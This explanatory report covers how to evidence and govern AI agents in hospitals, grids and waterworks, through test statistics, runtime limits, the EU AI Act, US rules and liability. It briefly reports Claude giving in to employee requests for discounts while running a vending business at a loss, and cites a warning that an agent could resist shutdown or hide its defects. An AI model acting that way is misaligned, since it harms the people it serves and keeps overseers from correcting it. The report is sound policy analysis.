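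Evidence from outside the trial can reduce the number of cases needed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes a Bayesian method that starts from an assessor's partial belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. It combines the test results with the least favourable prior that fits this belief. The method is useful for a device with a long history, but that initial confidence is hard to justify for a new agent.

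A related approach limits each stage to what the evidence supports. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping" for driverless cars, which predicts the chance of safe operation over a limited future period and keeps early deployment small. As safe operation continues, the predictions improve and the fleet can do more. Similarly, after a trial of 250 patients without a failure, a clinic could let its agent handle 50 more patients rather than 1,000 more.

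### The failure bands of IEC 61508

For decades, industrial engineers have had to decide how reliable a safety system must be. IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, sets four safety integrity levels. For a system that rarely has to act, such as an emergency shutdown, each level specifies a range for the average probability that the system fails when needed. The last column applies the 3/*n* rule.

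| Level | Allowed probability of failure when needed | Clean independent cases needed to show a rate below the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

A clean record of 250 cases would meet the numerical target for level 1 but fall just short of the target for level 2. The comparison is rough because the standard covers dedicated safety functions, not prescribing. The standard also requires evidence about how engineers designed and checked the system, so a clean record of any length is not enough by itself.

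An agent that adjusts a plant all day resembles functions that work often or continuously, which the standard puts in a separate category with limits on dangerous failures per hour. Level 1 requires fewer than 1 in 100,000 hours. Showing this through operation alone would take 300,000 hours, or about 34 years, without a dangerous failure. For level 4, where the limit is 1 in 100 million hours, it would take about 34,000 years. Running many identical plants at once would shorten the wait, but engineers mostly reach these levels by keeping the safety function simple enough to analyse.

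This is a strong reason to keep the safety function separate from the agent. If a float switch and a relay prevent overflow, the company has to show that those two devices are reliable enough, and it can judge the agent mainly on cost and service. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper, supports the same conclusion for a different reason. It argues that testing alone cannot make a language-model agent safe enough for critical work, because nobody can list its possible failures in advance.

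### When the count no longer applies

An agent's clean record applies only to the version that was running at the time. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests support a reliability claim only if they used the same version of the software. An updated language model may perform better on average and still make a mistake that the old one never made. A hospital whose supplier can update the model overnight may not know that the record no longer applies, so its contract should require the supplier to give notice of updates and let the hospital keep the old version while it tests the new one.

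The hospital can avoid starting from nothing by running the new model on thousands of stored cases and examining every decision that differs from the old model's. This could take a day instead of a year and would catch many of the errors an update introduces. It would not show how the new model talks to patients, because the patients' stored answers are replies to the old model's questions.

The count can also mislead when the patients change. Suppose an agent has renewed 30,000 prescriptions without a failure, but only 300 were for people with kidney disease. For those patients, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. If a kidney clinic joins and these patients become half of the agent's work, the overall failure rate could be as high as about 0.5%, which is 50 times the upper bound of 1 in 10,000 calculated from all 30,000 renewals. A separate count for each important group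 would show this risk before the clinic joined.

Runtime limits, such as a maximum dose, hold up better than staged autonomy when the model changes, because the same limits apply to the new model. They are just as vulnerable to a change in patients, since a dose that is safe for most adults may be too high for someone with failing kidneys.

### Systems that cannot be switched off

Much of this advice assumes that stopping is safe. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that, by default, agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, but a hospital must keep treating patients and a grid must keep supplying power. Strict limits also have drawbacks even when they work. An agent that may act only in the easiest cases leaves the hard ones to the same overworked staff, and a patient whose prescription renewal goes to a doctor with a six-week queue may run out of tablets. Stricter rules can also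 block harmless actions, according to the survey of agent research.

Aircraft designers have a partial answer to the lack of an off state. An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, but its backup controller can fly it in a safe circle, as Hobbs and colleagues explain. A spacecraft can similarly enter a safe orbit. A hospital could briefly extend existing prescriptions, and a grid could return to its conventional dispatch software and draw on reserve power stations. These holding states are temporary, and each must last longer than people need to take control. Reserves that cover 30 minutes can be enough if operators need 20 minutes to take over, but not if they need 45.

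A strict limit can also block recovery. In *SiLR*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave a language-model agent a simulated power grid in which some lines were already overloaded. Restoring the grid took several actions, and a checking program first tested each proposed action on a copy of the grid. When the program accepted only actions that left no line overloaded, the agent recovered in 0 of 21 attempts, because no first action could clear every overload. When the program instead accepted any action that overloaded no new line and made no existing overload more than slightly worse, the agent recovered in all 21.

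Without any checks, the agent recovered only once in 21 attempts, so well-designed limits made it more useful as well as safer. A looser rule based on the total overload did worse, with 9 recoveries at best. It could allow an action that changed the overloads on two lines from 10 and 10 to 19 and 0.1, because the total fell even though one line's overload nearly doubled. The experiment used a small test grid, situations known to be recoverable, and a simulator that matched the "real" grid exactly. A utility's model of its own network would be less accurate, especially during a storm.

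The amount of benefit lost to these limits also varies. In the water tank, the agent can still use 91% of the range between empty pipes and an overflow, so little is lost. In prescribing, no sensor shows where the safe range ends, and safe limits may exclude many of the patients who have the most trouble seeing a doctor. A clinic may reasonably accept a higher risk for these patients than for those with a doctor nearby, if it compares the agent's errors with the harm of going without treatment. A grid operator has less reason to accept such a risk, because it already has dispatch software that works. If it cannot name a holding state that lasts long enough for its staff to take over, it should let the agent advise on dispatch and leave control to the existing software.

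## Who must keep a human in charge, and who is liable

The advice from cyber-security agencies on limiting AI agents is voluntary. Some laws require organisations to keep people in charge, but the oversight rules in the broadest of them, the European Union's AI Act, will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. In the United States, the rules depend on the state and the job. Courts in Europe and the United States have not settled who is liable when an agent with valid authority harms someone.

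### Which systems the EU treats as high-risk

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that other EU law already requires an outside body to assess, as with many medical devices. It can also be high-risk because its intended purpose is listed in Annex III, which includes safety components used to run critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

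In July 2026, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for both groups. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The infrastructure examples in the table come from the Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, which is still a draft.

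| System | High-risk? | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| AI that monitors traffic and adjusts traffic lights | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that ranks emergency patients for treatment | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical device with AI that an outside body must assess | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
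| AI that forecasts electricity demand | No | – |
| AI that handles a cloud provider's fault reports | No | – |

The Commission had proposed exempting medical devices from much of the Act, but the Council and Parliament rejected this in May 2026, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*. Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that a pending revision of the device rules could still make those rules the main framework for these devices. In the EU, an agent that renewed prescriptions would probably count as a medical device, because the device rules cover software that informs treatment. National law would still determine whether anyone but a clinician may prescribe.

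The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of "safety component". According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system used only to improve performance, efficiency or convenience no longer qualifies, but one whose failure would endanger health or safety still does. An agent that sets chlorine doses should therefore still count as high-risk, even if its supplier describes it as a way to save chemicals, because a wrong dose can make people ill.

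The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) includes some examples that are hard to reconcile. The Commission treats software as high-risk if it detects anomalies on a power grid to support decisions about load or shutdown, but not if it detects anomalies for an operator to check or warns a control room of a likely outage. A supplier could describe the same product either way. Yet the Commission also writes that human involvement has no effect on whether an Annex III purpose is high-risk, and that a supplier cannot escape the category just by adding a human check.

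Under those guidelines, the Commission would also judge several linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, even if each does only a small part of the work. But an agent that restarts a hospital's servers would probably fall outside the infrastructure category, even though it could interrupt drug orders for an evening.

### What the provider and the deployer must do

Article 14 concerns the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires a design that people can "effectively" oversee while the system is in use. The overseers must be able to:

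- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use it, or to override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's own duties, where the deployer is the organisation that uses the system. A hospital or utility must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also report serious incidents immediately, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell people when an Annex III system helps to make decisions about them.

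The deployer must suspend the system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed. This rule is sound for an organisation with a working fallback, but a health service that had kept too few doctors to renew prescriptions by hand would have to choose between breaking the law and leaving patients without their drugs.

A deployer can also take on the provider's duties without intending to. The European Commission says this happens when an organisation changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A water company that bought a general office agent and connected it to its dosing controls would probably take on those duties. If the agent's original supplier had advertised such uses, it could not rely on terms of service that excluded them.

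### Article 14 and 2,000 actions a day

If a hospital agent takes 2,000 actions a day, one person overseeing it alone has about 14 seconds for each. If the agent were high-risk, Article 14 would not require her to approve every action, so the hospital could have her watch for alarms and review a sample instead.

She still has some of the five abilities at this volume. She can learn the agent's limits, and she can press a stop button if the hospital has a safe state to stop in. A training course can easily make her aware of automation bias, but that doesn't prove she resists it. Interpreting the output correctly takes longer than 14 seconds if she has to open a patient's record. The power to reverse an action "in any particular situation" is of little use if she never sees the action or if the patient has already taken the drug.

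Article 14 also requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. A regulator could read this as requiring more overseers for a more independent agent. But suppliers need only give overseers the required abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", and a supplier could argue that checking a weekly sample of its work is proportionate for an agent designed to work alone. The article sets no maximum workload and no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. It is more precise about identifying people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

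Technical standards could supply the missing numbers, but most do not exist yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that, under Article 43, providers of infrastructure AI will also assess their own compliance, with no outside body required.

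According to Orrick, the Annex III duties do not apply to a system put on the market before 2 December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies it after that date. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, which should include those used in many European hospitals and waterworks. For a private grid company, whether the duties apply may depend largely on whether replacing an agent's language model counts as a substantial modification.

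Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people. They argue that lawmakers assumed an AI system would have clear boundaries, fairly stable risks and a clear division of responsibility among the people behind it. Their opening example is an office vending machine that Anthropic's Claude ran for a month at a loss. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked, so the failure came from a pattern of decisions rather than any single output.

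Article 14 could still help expose human oversight that exists only on paper if hospitals had to demonstrate each of the five abilities under a real workload, for example by planting errors and counting how many their overseers caught. As it stands, a hospital could meet much of the article with a training course, a log and a stop button.

### American rules on prescribing and insurance

In the United States, states license the people who practise medicine and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Software that makes a prescribing decision could come under either authority. Doctronic, whose software recommends renewals in Utah's trial, considers its work part of medical practice and therefore a matter for the state. Some experts told ABC News that the company had entered the FDA's jurisdiction. In July 2026 Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had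 sought the FDA's permission.

Federal law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions from device regulation. The exemption covers software that makes recommendations to a health professional who can independently review the reasons for them, but not software that advises patients directly. As long as a Utah doctor approves every prescription renewal, Doctronic could try to argue that its software only advises the doctor. That argument becomes much weaker once renewals go out before any doctor has seen them. The Healthy Technology Act, which was introduced in Congress in January 2025 but has not been enacted, would let AI count as a prescriber if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved or cleared it.

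Utah, Texas and Wyoming can waive rules for particular AI companies, while lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Officials can end an experiment under a waiver if it goes badly, but before licensing an AI they would have to decide what evidence to require. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told ABC News that Utah had in effect already given a medical licence to something that is not human. He and other experts do not oppose AI prescribing, but want it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors.

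Several states allow only a clinician to refuse care on behalf of a health insurer. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits AI from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed clinician competent in the relevant field must make that decision after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas have since passed similar laws, though the details differ.

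SB 1120 is stronger than a rule that only requires a signature, because it specifies what the clinician must consider. A doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a refusal, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did, could hardly have considered a patient's history. To check this, a regulator would still need records of how long reviewers spent and which files they opened. The law also leaves out many patients. It does not govern Medicare, so it does not affect the WISeR trial. Federal law also largely shields employers from state insurance rules when they pay for their workers' care themselves.

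### What grid and water regulators require

The main US rules for controlling power grids and waterworks predate language-model agents, and they mostly regulate the people in the control room. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, requires grid companies to staff real-time control desks with certified operators but does not require those operators to approve every automatic action.

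NERC has separate rules for automatic schemes that, for example, disconnect a power station when a particular line fails. The regional reliability coordinator must review such a scheme before it enters service, and planners must re-evaluate it at least every five years. These reviews work because engineers can examine every response the scheme can make, as they can with a relay, but they can't do this with an AI agent. A utility could comply with NERC's rules by having the agent propose actions to a certified operator, but compliance would not show that the operator had time to check them.

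The rules for drinking water come closer to requiring human decisions. Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's 1999 guidelines, anyone who makes process-control decisions that affect public health through water quality or quantity must hold a certificate. A certified operator must also be available on every shift, though not necessarily at the plant. An agent that chose a chlorine dose would be making such a decision, and it cannot hold a certificate. The utility might argue that its operator made the decision when she set the agent's limits. That argument is reasonable if she understood the limits and could change them, but much less so if a supplier chose them.

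Regulators in ten US states and Ontario jointly recommend more specific rules for treatment plants that run unattended. Every major alarm should shut the plant down automatically, and the plant should not restart by itself. Staff should be able to run all its functions by hand. These rules would limit an AI agent without anyone having to predict its behaviour.

### Green's argument against oversight mandates

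Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, questions whether mandatory oversight helps at all. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some prohibited fully automated decisions, some required that a person be able to override the algorithm, and some required human involvement to be "meaningful". His argument has three steps:

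1. The policies assume that people can judge an algorithm's advice and correct its mistakes.
2. Research shows that people mostly cannot do this reliably, and that explanations or warnings do not solve the problem.
3. The policies therefore make flawed algorithms look acceptable, and let agencies and suppliers shift responsibility for failures onto the people overseeing them.

Green would require an agency that wants to use an algorithm for a decision to justify using one at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to review and approve the agency's case before it went ahead.

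Under this rule, Utah would have needed evidence that reviewing 5–10% of renewals afterward protects patients, and the medical board would have seen the plan before the launch. A hospital subject to Article 14 would have to show that it had trained its overseers and that they catch errors.

Article 14 names automation bias, which defenders of oversight mandates can cite as evidence that lawmakers have learned from this research. But Laux and Ruschemeier note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the provider's duty is to enable awareness of the bias, and that the Act gives providers and deployers unequal responsibility for reducing it. A hospital's staffing and targets can encourage careless approval even when the supplier has designed the screen well.

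A better reply is that overseers do more than catch errors. A patient refused treatment needs someone who can hear her objection and change the decision, even if that person would not have noticed the mistake unprompted. Green's burden of proof could also keep a worse status quo in place. Doctors who renew prescriptions with little review have never had to prove that their method works, and a long delay would hurt patients without a doctor. Public reviewers could become overloaded too, and Utah alone has about 40 proposals waiting.

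These replies support keeping people involved, but they don't justify assuming that an overseer will catch the software's errors. Green is right to demand evidence where a safety case relies on that assumption. A hospital could make the comparison fair by testing its existing practice and the new arrangement on the same planted errors.

### The moral crumple zone and the death in Tempe

Green's concern about shifted responsibility resembles the "moral crumple zone" that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when a human operator takes the blame for an automated system's failure, this protects the system and the company behind it rather than the human.

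On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and never identified her as a pedestrian. When it finally recognised an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to prevent false alarms. Uber also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving.

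Vasquez had been looking at her phone. The board named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for charging the company. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

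Tempe is an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone, because Vasquez had some control. An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision, and watching a phone is a clearer failure than losing concentration. But Uber had decided how the car would brake, how many people would watch it and how closely to supervise them. It relied on one person as its main protection, although people are known to be bad at long, monotonous monitoring, and she was the only one to face criminal punishment.

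A doctor who supervises a prescribing agent could end up in a similar position. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told ABC News that he envisions AI taking over enough routine work for doctors to manage thousands more patients. If doctors' names stayed on the prescriptions, each doctor would be answerable for far more decisions than they could review.

### Liability for one wrong renewal

Suppose doctors no longer check prescription renewals in advance, and an agent renews lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, for a woman whose kidneys have begun to fail. The agent asked about recent blood tests, but she did not mention the one that showed her kidney problem. Her potassium rises, which lisinopril can cause in people with kidney disease, and she goes to hospital with a disturbed heart rhythm. The table shows how a claim for her injury would proceed under American law.

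| Party | Main ground for liability | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | She bears a share of the fault if she carelessly withheld information | Whether it was careless if the question was unclear or nobody had explained the test to her |
| Pharmacist | Dispensing a drug despite an obvious error | Whether pharmacists can rely on the prescriber's judgement, as courts have often allowed, when no doctor exercised any |
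| Supervising doctor | Falling below the standard of a competent doctor | Whether a named prescriber who never saw the case owed this patient a duty |
| Deployer | Careless design, testing or supervision of the service | Whether courts will compare the agent with a competent doctor or with other software |
| Model developer | Supplying a defective product or failing to warn about its limits | Whether a language model is a product, and whether the fault lay in the model or in the deployer's use of it |

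If the doctor had approved the renewal in advance, a court could apply ordinary malpractice law. Later in the trial, when renewals go out unchecked, Utah's promise not to discipline her would not protect her from a lawsuit. The deployer is the most natural defendant, because it chose the questions, the list of drugs and the amount of review. Its terms of service may disclaim responsibility, as Doctronic's did, but courts have sometimes refused to enforce such waivers in medical care. In 1963, California's Supreme Court refused to enforce one that a hospital had made patients sign.

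The amount the patient receives can depend on how a court divides the fault. Utah makes each defendant pay only its own share. If her losses were $200,000 and a jury put 20% of the fault on her, 10% on the doctor, 50% on the deployer and 20% on the developer, she could recover $160,000. If the deployer had gone out of business without insurance, she would lose its $100,000 share and receive $60,000. States could reduce this risk by requiring insurance before they waive a licensing rule.

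An AI agent cannot pay damages, and a California law in force since January 2026 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. DeBardeleben warns that giving an agent something of its own to lose might make matters worse, because it could then resist being shut down or hide its defects.

FDA approval could make it harder for the patient to win a lawsuit. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the agency's strictest form of device approval blocks many claims under state law. Devices that reach the market by the more common route, which mainly requires similarity to an existing device, get much less protection from such claims. A prescribing agent that passed the strictest review might be safer, but any patients it harmed could have fewer ways to recover their losses.

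The EU has settled one of the American questions by treating software, including AI, as a product under its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that a defect was likely. The patient would still have to sue a careless hospital or doctor under national law, and the Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal that would have made fault-based claims over AI easier to prove.
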